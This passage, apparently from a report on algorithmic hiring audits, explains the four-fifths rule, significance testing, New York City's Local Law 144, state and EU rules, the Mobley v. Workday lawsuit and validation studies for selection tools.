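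The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same method to hiring later that year in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). The government accused a suburban district near St. Louis of refusing to hire Black teachers. Over two school years, the district had hired 405 new teachers, 15 of them Black. The government wanted to compare this with all teachers in the city and county of St. Louis, of whom 15.4% were Black. At that rate, the expected number of Black hires was 62, more than six standard deviations above the actual number. The district wanted to leave out the city, which would reduce the Black share to 5.7% and the expected number to 23, less than two standard deviations above the actual number. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which labor market to use.

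Justice Stevens, who dissented, thought the government had already proved enough. One of his clerks had calculated that random selection would produce a shortfall as large as the smaller one only about 5% of the time. That figure matches a one-sided test, which counts only shortfalls. A two-sided test, which also counts equally large surpluses, gives about 8%. The same 15 teachers are therefore borderline or fairly weak evidence depending on the choice of test, which many reports don't mention.

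In both cases, which concerned intentional discrimination, the Court compared the people chosen with an outside population rather than with applicants. Courts have since used similar tests for disparate impact claims, where the two-proportion test is usually more suitable because the employer knows who applied. The Court also said in *Hazelwood* that it did not mean to require precise calculations of significance.

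Justice Powell objected in *Castaneda* that ruling out chance does not establish purposeful discrimination. His objection has less force in a disparate impact case, where the plaintiff doesn't have to prove purpose. But even a very high z-score can't show which practice caused a gap, and the plaintiff has to show that too.

Courts have given the four-fifths ratio a secondary role. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court described the rule as no more than a rule of thumb for courts. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court said it could be a helpful benchmark but refused to treat it as generally decisive. Raghavan and Kim collect decisions in which a ratio below 0.8 was not enough to show disparate impact because the sample was small, and others in which a ratio above 0.8 did not protect the employer. Judges tend to consider the size of the gap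 and its statistical significance together, without a fixed formula.

### High and low selection rates

The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts selections or rejections. Suppose an employer passes 99% of one group and 95% of another. The impact ratio is 0.96, well above four-fifths. But the second group's rejection rate is 5%, five times the first group's 1%. With 1,000 people in each group, the size of z is 5.2 whichever outcome the auditor counts.

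Raghavan and Kim show the reverse problem with two employers. One hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. The other hires 90% and 73%, a ratio of 0.81. The four-fifths rule flags only the first employer, although that employer rejects 5 more of every 1,000 Black applicants than it would if it hired them at the white rate, and the second rejects 170 more. A significance test would detect the second gap with just over 40 applicants in each group but would need about 5,300 in each to detect the first.

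A scoring tool therefore has no single impact ratio. Suppose the scores in two groups follow bell curves of the same width, and group B's average is half a standard deviation below group A's.

| Cut-off | Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio | B's rejection rate compared with A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97.7% | 93.3% | 0.95 | 2.9 times |
| At group A's average | 50.0% | 30.9% | 0.62 | 1.4 times |
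| High | 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.27 | 1.02 times |

The scores are the same in every row, so a vendor can't truthfully claim that its model passes the four-fifths rule without saying where its clients set the cut-off. Some clients have no cut-off and work down the ranking. New York City's audit law uses a different ratio for scores.

Whether selections or rejections matter more is a matter of judgment. When an employer fills a few desirable jobs from a large pool, the share selected is the natural measure. When almost everyone passes, as in a background check, the harm falls on the few who fail. An auditor of such a check should report the rejection rates as well, because the selection ratio will be close to 1 even if one group fails much more often than another.

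### Several comparisons at once

If no position has a real disparity and the tests are independent, an auditor who tests twenty positions at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The Federal Judicial Center's reference guide on statistics for US judges lists "How many tests have been done?" among its questions for evaluating a result.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests. With twenty tests, each would need a p-value below 0.25%, or a z of about 3.0, which happens to be close to the upper end of the Supreme Court's "two or three" standard deviations. The correction makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it also misses many real disparities.

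Bommasani and colleagues used the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg correction on the pymetrics positions. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit of 5% multiplied by its rank and divided by the number of tests. The auditor then finds the largest p-value at or below its limit and flags that position and every position ranked before it.

Suppose five positions have p-values of 0.4%, 1.8%, 2.5%, 4.5% and 60%. Their limits are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, so the correction flags the first three. The auditor would flag four without correction and only one with Bonferroni.

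A reader can check these corrections only if the auditor reports every test, including those that showed no significant disparity. If a company runs twenty comparisons and publishes only the best five, those five are no more informative than five it chose for an invented reason.

### From a rule of thumb to a software metric

Computer scientists wanted a definition of discrimination that a program could check, and Feldman and colleagues supplied one in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), a formula with the 0.8 threshold. Watkins and Chen trace how this formula departs from the Guidelines. The agencies had written that a low ratio was generally evidence of disparate impact, but the formula made a low ratio the definition. The formula also applied to any yes-or-no decision, while the agencies had written for employment, and it left out the exceptions for small samples and for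 smaller gaps that are still significant.

The 2015 formula from Feldman and colleagues differs from the Guidelines in two smaller ways that can reverse a result. First, the Guidelines compare each group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often, while the formula divides by the majority group's rate. In *Teal*, the Guidelines' ratio is 0.59, which indicates adverse impact on the white candidates. The formula divides the Black promotion rate by the white one and gives 1.70, which indicates no adverse impact. Second, a ratio of exactly 0.80, like the Hispanic applicants' ratio in the agencies' example, passes under the Guidelines but fails under the formula.

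Feldman and colleagues treated the four-fifths value more carefully than many of their readers did, writing that they used it for "notational convenience only". They also described a technique for altering data until the ratio passes, which several fairness toolkits later included.

When Watkins and Chen surveyed seven such tools in February 2022, six suggested an 80% threshold. People had downloaded the four open-source ones more than 600,000 times. One of these, Aequitas, extended the threshold to other measures, such as false positive rates, for which no agency had proposed it. The documentation for pymetrics's toolkit called four-fifths "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold, but Watkins and Chen found a data scientist using it who took the 80% threshold from IBM's toolkit. Watkins and Chen concede that it's hard to prove how far the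 2015 paper caused this. The toolkits may also have changed since the survey.

Their distinction between disparate impact as a body of law, as a court's or regulator's finding and as a metric is most useful when someone outside the technical team reads the output. Suppose a toolkit reports "disparate impact: 0.85, pass" for a bank's loan model. The metric may be correct, but no court or regulator has made a finding, and the fair lending regulations that apply contain no four-fifths threshold. A label such as "selection rate ratio", which Fairlearn uses, would have avoided the confusion.

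### Training a model to pass the test

Raghavan and Kim mainly argue that it matters when someone applies the test. In a lawsuit, the ratio or the z-test describes decisions that an employer has already made about real applicants. A developer can also use the ratio while building a model, by setting the training software to find the most accurate model with a ratio of at least 0.8. More often, developers test a finished model, remove the inputs that contribute to the gap, rebuild the model and test again until it passes. They may do so in good faith, but this makes it harder for a rejected applicant to prove the first step of a case.

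Using the test as a target gives developers a reason to game it. They choose the test data, so they can improve the result without changing how the model treats real applicants. A developer can raise women's selection rate by adding well-qualified women to the data. If the standard is statistical significance, a smaller data set makes a pass more likely. For a tool that searches a platform and recommends ten people to a recruiter, the developer can define the pool as everyone on the platform or only those in the right industry, and pick whichever gives the better ratio.

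Testing repeatedly can have the same effect without any intent to cheat. Suppose a model's true selection rates are 50% and 37.5%, a ratio of 0.75, and the developer tests it on samples of 100 people from each group. The measured ratio will be 0.8 or more about 35% of the time by chance. If the developer makes five versions that are no better than this and tests each on a new sample, the chance that at least one will pass is nearly 90%. A final test of the chosen model on data not used to choose it removes most of this advantage, but the developer still has to guess who will apply. Raghavan and Kim point out that a model with equal selection rates in New York City may not have them in Atlanta.

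Equal selection rates also don't show who within each group gets selected. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 50 of each would do the job well, and a model selects 40 of each. Its predictions are accurate for men, so 36 of the 40 men it selects are good. Its predictions for women are no better than chance, so only 20 of the 40 women it selects are good. The impact ratio is 1.0 and z is zero, but the model rejects 30 of the 50 good women and only 14 of the 50 good men. The women it selects will also perform worse on average than the men, which may confirm a prejudiced manager's opinion and lower women's ratings in the records used to train the next model.

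The tests also don't measure validity, because they use only the model's decisions and each person's group, not whether the decisions were right. A model that selected people at random would tend to pass, although the employer could hardly defend it as a measure of ability.

After an employer starts using a model, auditors can only partly measure its accuracy, because nobody learns how rejected applicants would have performed. The training data usually includes outcomes, so Raghavan and Kim want audits during development to report the model's accuracy overall and for each group, and to check whether a given score predicts the same performance in every group.

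These additions would expose the model that guesses about women. They don't prevent gaming, since a developer also chooses the data and outcomes used to measure accuracy. Raghavan and Kim accept this, and argue that passing an audit before release should not protect a company from later claims.

### The ratio as a first screen

Raghavan and Kim would keep the ratio and the significance tests as a first step, partly because, unlike measures of accuracy, they don't depend on recorded outcomes, which may themselves be biased. If supervisors have underrated women for years, a model that predicts low ratings for women will look accurate in an audit. Comparing selection rates will still reveal the gap, and the employer then has to show that the difference reflects ability.

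The ratio is also easier to justify now than its history suggests. California's drafters chose it because their staff couldn't run significance tests. Today any spreadsheet can run one, but a vendor with millions of applications will find that nearly every gap is statistically significant, so it still needs to know how large the gap is. The ratio shows this in a way that an employer or a rejected applicant can understand.

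The ratio works best as a screen when paired with a significance test, and failing either one should prompt a closer look. Bommasani and colleagues counted a position only if it failed both, which suits researchers who want to avoid overstating their findings. An auditor who did the same would overlook the second employer in the table, which has 500 missing selections. If failing one test is enough, the auditor will investigate some gaps that turn out to be chance, but a first look takes little effort. When the pool is too small for either measure to be reliable, the auditor should report the interval and collect more data before calling the result a pass.

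The four-fifths threshold has no special authority. A ratio of 0.79 is hardly different from 0.81, and the threshold would lose its official source if the EEOC carries out its plan to rescind the Guidelines. Title VII would still require the complainant to prove a disparity. The company with a ratio of 0.6 and a z of 6.3 would have trouble disputing the disparity under any of these tests, and would do better to find out whether the model's scores predict good customer service.

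## Audits required by law: New York City and elsewhere

If the company hiring customer-service staff filled those jobs in New York City, the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) would bar it from using its model until an independent auditor had calculated the impact ratio and the company had posted the result on its website. Employers have had to comply since July 2023. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so the company could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the model.

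### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers software that scores, ranks, classifies or recommends job applicants, or employees up for promotion. A computer must have determined at least some of the inputs or their weights, so the law doesn't cover a formula that a manager wrote by hand. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's 2023 rules, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

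That definition is easy to avoid. Suppose the company gives the model's score 40% of the weight, a recruiter's rating 40% and a language test 20%. The score doesn't outweigh the recruiter's rating, so the company probably needs no audit, even though the score will still determine who gets many of the interviews. The rules also cover only people who have applied for a specific position, which leaves out software that searches professional profiles for people to invite to apply.

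The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can choose the auditor and supply the data. The audit compares applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The Northeastern auditors of pymetrics had left out these combinations. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

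For a tool that selects applicants or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio. The city illustrates this with a résumé-screening tool that has assessed more than 2,500 people. Every racial group has a ratio of at least 0.84. Of the 14 combinations of sex and race, only Native American women fall below four-fifths, with a ratio of 0.79. The vendor supplied records from employers, who had selected 7 of the 17 women in this group. One more selection would have raised the group's ratio to 0.90.

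The auditor could also have left that ratio out, since the rules allow the exclusion of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still give the excluded group's size and selection rate, so a reader could work out the ratio. Excluding such a small group is reasonable, but the rules don't require a significance test or a confidence interval for the remaining ratios. They mention significance only in a provision that lets an employer use test data if it has too few records of its own for a "statistically significant bias audit". Statistical significance applies to a gap between groups rather than to an audit, so auditors have to decide for themselves what the phrase means.

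An employer may also rely on an audit that pools many employers' records, as long as it contributed its own or has never used the tool. In its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, the research institute Data & Society read the law as requiring employers to account for how their systems treat the actual population of job seekers. A pooled audit can't show this for any one employer. An audit of pymetrics could satisfy the city's rules by reporting only the pooled ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants, even though that ratio hid the adverse impact in individual positions.

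According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), auditors may also exclude certain time periods from the data if they disclose the exclusion, and the rules let them decide how to get access to the algorithm and how to interpret the evidence.

A company that uses a tool without an audit faces a penalty of up to $500 for the first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts separately. Thirty days of use could cost up to $44,000. A low ratio carries no penalty under this law, but applicants can still sue and the city's human rights commission can act. A published ratio of 0.6 would help either of them with the first step of a case.

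### Scores and the median

Many tools produce a score and let the employer choose the cut-off. Under the city's first draft of the rules, in September 2022, one group's average score would have been divided by another's. That ratio depends on where the scale starts. If two groups average 50 and 60, the ratio is 0.83, but if the vendor adds 100 points to every score, it rises to 0.94 for the same applicants.

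The final rules use the median instead. The auditor finds the median score of everyone in the sample and then calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above that median:

impact ratio = group's scoring rate / highest group's scoring rate.

Adding points to every score no longer changes the result, and a vendor can't improve it by picking a convenient cut-off. But the ratio describes an employer's decisions only if the employer advances about half of its applicants. Suppose the company has 1,000 applicants and interviews the 100 with the highest scores. The model gives a bonus for experience at a large call center where most of the staff are men, and nearly everyone with that experience would have scored above the median without the bonus.

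| | Men (600) | Women (400) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 300 (50%) | 200 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Among the top 100, interviewed | 84 (14%) | 16 (4%) | 0.29 |

The audit would report perfect equality, although men are three and a half times as likely as women to get an interview. The gap among interviewed applicants has a z-score of 5.2, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

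The median can also exaggerate a gap. If the two groups in the earlier bell-curve example are equally large, the median rule gives a ratio of 0.67 wherever the employer sets the cut-off. The actual ratio ranges from 0.95 at the low cut-off to 0.27 at the high one. The required calculations are a minimum, so an auditor can add the ratio at the employer's own cut-off. Without that ratio, readers of the audit learn little about who gets the job.

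In the city's own example of a scoring tool, the employer may keep using the score without looking into two large gaps between groups. The tool rates 168 applicants for "culture fit", and 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. Fisher's exact test gives that gap a p-value of 2%, which is weak evidence because the pair is the most extreme of 91 possible pairs of groups. White men have a ratio of 0.47, which is also far below four-fifths.

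### How many employers complied

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the audits and notices to applicants that the law requires. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13, each less than 5% of the total.

The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. Each employer decides whether its tool fits the definition, and an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer ignored the law, decided it didn't apply, or uses no such tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

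Nearly all the audits that researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence that hiring tools are fair, because an employer with a bad result could stop using the tool, or decide that the law doesn't cover it, and publish nothing. A higher penalty for failing to publish wouldn't solve this problem unless the city could also find out which employers use these tools.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit that judged the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and identified 17 possible violations, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. The staff could not confirm the violations because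 they faced much the same difficulty as the students.

The department had received two complaints about hiring tools in roughly two years, and three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI. Applicants to these employers don't know they have anything to complain about, so we can infer almost nothing about compliance from the small number of complaints.

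According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department agreed to most of the recommendations. It also has more staff, more money and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The department's main initiatives in 2026 concerned pricing, subscriptions and algorithmic decisions more broadly. Better enforcement should produce more audits, but they would still use the same ratios and have no passing mark.

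In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software they wrote to perform the audit. They found that the choice of metrics, the range of groups covered and the reliability of the data needed attention before other governments copied the law. Other governments have mostly taken a different approach.

### State laws that leave measurement open

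California's Civil Rights Council issued employment regulations, in force since October 1, 2025, that apply the state's discrimination law to automated decisions. They don't require employers to test for bias, but when an applicant sues, a court may consider whether the employer tested, how recent and thorough the testing was, what the results were and how the employer responded. A court may also consider the absence of testing. If the customer-service company had found a ratio of 0.6 and changed nothing, its audit could count against it.

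Unlike New York City's rules, this approach lets a court give more weight to a careful test than to a poor one. But an employer can't know in advance how much testing is enough. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes the state's requirements as increasingly complex for employers.

Separate California privacy regulations on automated decisions apply from January 1, 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They give people a right to opt out of some of these decisions. An employer may refuse an opt-out from a hiring tool that it uses only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, if the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The regulations don't specify how to measure either condition.

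Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to prohibit employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, whatever its purpose. AI Law Tracker lists the amendment as in effect since January 1, 2026. Employers must tell workers and applicants when they use AI for decisions such as hiring, and they may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. The law doesn't require an audit, but an employer can hardly know its model's effect without measuring it. The zip code rule is easier to check but limited, since an employer can remove zip codes from a model and still use the length of an applicant's commute.

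Colorado has moved away from testing. Its 2024 AI law would have required companies to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out regular impact assessments. The state replaced that law on May 14, 2026, before it took effect, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law applies from January 1, 2027.

In *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) describes duties under Colorado's new AI law that mostly concern individual decisions. An employer must tell people before it uses an automated tool for an important decision. Someone who gets a bad result must receive a plain explanation within 30 days, and can correct wrong data and ask for a meaningful human review. In a discrimination suit under state law, the developer and the employer share liability according to fault, but the developer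 is liable only if the employer used the tool as intended.

Testing could still affect how a court divides that liability. A vendor that had tested its model at one cut-off and warned customers about lower impact ratios at other cut-offs would have a good argument against an employer that ignored the warning. The human reviews may also help an auditor, since a record of how often reviewers reverse the tool's rejections in each group could reveal errors that an impact ratio doesn't show.

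Colorado's attorney general was still revising the detailed rules in October 2026. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months to comply. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". That may exclude most cases of disparate impact, in which nobody intended the disparity.

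In December 2025, New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted rules that set out the whole disparate impact argument. The rules cover automated hiring tools as well as older practices, and they require an employer to show that a practice with a disparate impact is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. They set no fixed ratio for the first step, which is showing that a disparate impact exists. Of the four states' rules, New Jersey's are the closest to a court's reasoning and give auditors the least guidance on which number to report.

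### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

The EU's counterpart to disparate impact is indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts people of a protected group at "a particular disadvantage". An employer can justify the rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. The EU's directives set no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule, and courts have accepted much smaller gaps as evidence of disadvantage.

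In the *Seymour-Smith* case, two British women challenged a rule that employees needed two years in a job before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The ratio was 0.89, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, so an auditor applying that test would not have gone on to ask whether the rule was justified. The European Court of Justice said in 1999 that these figures did not appear to show a large enough difference, but that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted over a long period. The British House of Lords found in 2000 that the gap had persisted and was enough, but accepted the government's justification for the rule.

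Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell reviewed European cases in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) and concluded that courts' decisions about whom to compare, and how large a gap matters, depend too much on context to become a fixed test. They proposed a common starting point for the evidence, called conditional demographic disparity. The auditor first calculates

demographic disparity = group's share of rejected applicants − group's share of selected applicants,

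and then repeats the calculation within categories that have a legitimate bearing on the decision, such as the position applied for.

The employer in the earlier example selects 20% of applicants from every group for one position and 80% for another. Of the 400 Black applicants, 300 apply for the more selective position, compared with 100 of the 400 white applicants.

| | Black share of rejected | Black share of selected | Disparity |
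|---|---|---|---|
| Both positions together | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| More selective position | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Less selective position | 25% | 25% | 0 |

The conditional measure shows that the whole disparity comes from which position people applied for. Whether this excuses the employer depends on why they applied where they did. If its recruiters steered Black applicants toward the position with fewer openings, comparing applicants only within each position hides the discrimination. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of legitimate categories to judges and lawmakers, which is sensible because calculation can't determine which categories are legitimate.

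Averaging the categories can also hide a disparity. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, a software toolkit that adopted the measure, weights each category by its size. In the earlier table, the disparity is 21 points for Position X and zero for Position Y, but the weighted average is 5 points. An auditor should report each category separately.

The EU's AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk. The companies that build them must examine their training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The Act doesn't prescribe a ratio, but it helps with missing data by allowing developers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive information such as ethnicity when they can't otherwise detect and correct bias.

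The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for these duties, and in July AI Law Tracker still listed that date for the Act's main obligations. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for hiring tools until December 2, 2027 at the latest. Developers should check the current official text before relying on either date. In the meantime, the older law on indirect discrimination applies to employers.

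### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched U.S. test of these ideas is a lawsuit that Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, filed against Workday in February 2023. He alleged that employers using Workday's software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

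The court hasn't decided whether the tools discriminate. It rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed. In July 2024 it held that the applicants could sue Workday as an agent of the employers. The court distinguished Workday's software from a spreadsheet, as Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*. A company that sells a spreadsheet isn't responsible when an employer uses it to filter out everyone over 40, but Workday's software allegedly takes part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

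On May 16, 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the age claim in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025) proceed as a nationwide collective action open to applicants aged 40 and over. More than 15,000 have joined. Law360 reported that in 2026 the judge let the claims under California law proceed and refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question of whether job applicants can bring age claims of this kind.

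In September 2026 the applicants asked to bring their claims as a class action. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the judge to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Judge Rita Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

The applicants still have to prove the first step of their case. Judge Lin wrote in 2025 that common evidence could establish a significant disparity, the practice responsible and that the practice caused the disparity, because the applicants had allegedly faced the same recommendation system. Workday now argues that there is no single system. It describes three features, built by two companies and trained on different data, that each employer can turn on and configure.

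The applicants also lack data. Workday says that the records they obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyze age, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. The applicants had asked for the records of Workday's customers, but the court refused because those records are in separate accounts that Workday can't freely access. The court also let Workday keep its bias tests of one feature, Candidate Skills Match, confidential because Workday's lawyers had used them to give legal advice.

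The most direct evidence would be a comparison of how often each feature favored older and younger applicants for the same job. If employers supplied the records, the experts could estimate age from graduation dates, a method Judge Lin noted in an earlier case against Google. Someone who finished college at 35 would look younger than they are, but such errors usually make a real gap look smaller. The experts would also have to decide what counts as an unfavorable result. Candidate Skills Match rates applicants as strong, good, fair or low, and the judge left open whether any rating below "strong" counts as a failure to recommend the applicant.

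Causation will be harder to prove, because employers may have rejected older applicants for reasons of their own. Workday points out that the applicants report the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. The applicants' experiences therefore can't establish what the software did. The similarity is also weak evidence for Workday, since people who join a lawsuit about being rejected will tend to report rejections from both groups of employers.

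A better study would follow employers before and after they turned on a feature. Suppose they interviewed 20% of older applicants and 25% of younger ones beforehand, and the rate for older applicants then fell to 15% while the rate for younger ones stayed the same. The ratio of the two rates would fall from 0.80 to 0.60. If it stayed at 0.80 over the same period at similar employers that never used the feature, and the mix of applicants and jobs didn't change, the fall would be a reasonable estimate of the feature's effect. The final ratio would overstate that effect, because older applicants were already at a disadvantage.

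Showing that the software caused a disparity still wouldn't be enough to win the age claim. Under federal age discrimination law, a defendant can argue that a practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to prove than business necessity. To defend against the race and sex claims under Title VII, the defendant would need evidence that the software's recommendations relate to the job.

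## Testing business necessity

Once rejected applicants have shown that the model selects women at 60% of the rate for men, the company must show that the model is job related and consistent with business necessity. Since 1978 the usual evidence has been a validation study that follows the Uniform Guidelines. In June 2026 the Justice Department advised that employers don't need such studies, because most selection procedures can be presumed job related until someone proves otherwise. This advice doesn't bind courts, so auditors still need to know what a sound study requires.

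### Three kinds of validation

The Code of Federal Regulations' *General standards for validity studies* (2008) accept three kinds of study: criterion-related, content and construct validation.

A criterion-related study checks whether people with higher scores also do better on a measure of job performance, which psychologists call the criterion. Under the Department of Labor's *Technical standards for validity studies* (1978), the employer normally starts by analyzing the job to establish which behavior or results matter. It can skip the full analysis for simple measures such as error rates, absenteeism and length of service, if it can show that they matter in that workplace. The correlation between scores and performance must then be statistically significant at the 5% level.

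The quick way to do this study is to score people who already work for the company. A better way is to score applicants, hire without looking at the scores, and compare the scores with performance a year later. Few employers used to accept that delay, but software makes it easier because a company can run a new model in the background for one hiring round.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical standards for content validity studies* allow content validation, which needs no correlation, to the extent that a procedure is "a representative sample of the content of the job". The company's timed exercise might qualify, because applicants answer customers' messages, as customer-service staff do. The Guidelines rule out this method for tests of traits such as intelligence, personality or leadership, and therefore for most AI screening tools, which infer something about a person from a résumé,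 a recording or a game. Even for the exercise, the company would have to show that the model grades answers by the qualities that make them good.

To use construct validation, which is for traits, the company would have to show that its model measures a trait such as patience and that the trait matters in customer service. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical standards for construct validity studies* describe construct validation as an "extensive and arduous effort" that takes a series of studies, including criterion-related ones. A vendor who says that a game measures attention or appetite for risk has taken on this burden.

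The Guidelines don't accept a vendor's reputation, sales literature or testimonials in place of any of these studies. When a selection process has adverse impact, the employer should also keep validity evidence for each component that has adverse impact, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2016). The Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 items of documentation that the Guidelines call essential for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. These items include a full description of each criterion and how the employer measured it, the average and spread of the scores, and any statistical adjustments. A study that leaves out an essential item without good reason is "incomplete".

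The Office presents the list as proof of overreach and quotes the law professor Gail Heriot, who calls the requirements "incomprehensible" to a typical employer. The complaint is fair for a firm that hires ten people a year, but much weaker for a vendor that sells one model to hundreds of employers, because a competent data science team records most of the items anyway and a reader needs them to find mistakes.

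### Working through a criterion-related study

Suppose the company scores 300 of its customer-service employees, 200 men and 100 women, and compares the scores with ratings of how well the employees handle customers. The correlation, r, is 0.25, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

Squaring the correlation shows that the scores account for about 6% of the variance in ratings (0.25² = 0.0625). The other 94% reflects everything else, including luck and careless rating. The correlation is clearly significant, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.35. A company with fewer than about 120 employees would have less than an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of this size.

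The figure of 0.25 probably understates how well the score predicts performance among applicants. The company has ratings only for people it hired, and their scores may be much more alike than those of everyone who applied. If applicants' scores have a standard deviation U times as large as employees' scores, the standard correction is

r for applicants = rU / √[1 + r²(U² − 1)].

With U = 1.5, this gives 0.375 / √1.078, or about 0.36, and the share of variance rises to 13%.

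The correction assumes that scores and performance have the same straight-line relationship, with the same scatter, among low-scoring applicants the company never hired. It also assumes that the company selected people on this score. If the company hired its employees through interviews years before the model existed, the formula may overcorrect. Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) that psychologists have made this mistake on a large scale. When they applied the correction more cautiously, the average validity of cognitive ability tests fell from an earlier estimate of 0.51 to 0.31.

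Vendors may also correct for unreliable ratings. If a vendor assumes, as is common, that two supervisors' ratings of the same employee correlate at 0.52, it can divide 0.36 by √0.52 and report 0.50. Each correction has a rationale, but together they double the correlation in the data. The Guidelines sensibly require employers to show the uncorrected figure too.

A correlation of 0.36 between scores and performance is useful. Suppose half of the 1,000 applicants would be above-average performers, and scores and performance follow bell curves. If the company interviews the 420 people with the highest scores, about 268 of them (64%) would be above average, compared with 210 if it chose at random. It would also reject 232 above-average performers, who would make up 40% of those it turns away.

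The study doesn't show that the company's cut-off is right, or that the correlation is strong enough to outweigh the disparity. The Guidelines set no minimum correlation, but they call for "close review" of a low correlation from a large sample when the adverse impact is large.

Selecting on a weak predictor can also produce a larger gap between groups than selecting on performance would. Half of the men and 30% of the women passed the company's cut-off. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the women's average is about 0.52 standard deviations below the men's. If the score also predicts equally well for both groups, the expected difference in performance is that gap multiplied by the score's correlation with performance, 0.36 × 0.52, or only 0.19 standard deviations. If the company could select on performance itself, with a bar that half the men cleared, about 42% of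 the women would clear it too, and the impact ratio would be 0.85 instead of 0.6. So even when a score is valid, most of the disparity can come from its weakness as a predictor.

### Why accuracy isn't validation

Developers more often report accuracy. If 85% of employees have a satisfactory rating, a program that predicts "satisfactory" for everyone is 85% accurate but doesn't distinguish between applicants. Reporting the correlation between scores and outcomes, or comparing outcomes for people with high and low scores, avoids this problem. Neither method helps if the recorded outcome is the wrong one.

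Many models learn from past hiring decisions. The pymetrics tool, for example, learns to distinguish a client's current employees from other people, so its labels reflect the client's earlier choices. High accuracy then shows that such a tool picks the kind of people the client already employs, but the data can't show whether they do the job better than the people the client rejected.

Performance ratings measure job performance more directly, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a study that relied on them in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). The company ran a paper mill in North Carolina and used two general ability tests. Four months before trial, it hired a psychologist, who spent half a day at the mill and designed a study that plant officials carried out without him. Supervisors compared employees in pairs and picked the one who did the "better job". The Court found no way to know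 which qualities the supervisors were judging, or whether they all judged the same ones. The study also covered experienced white workers, mostly in senior jobs, whereas the applicants who took the tests were younger and less experienced, and many were not white.

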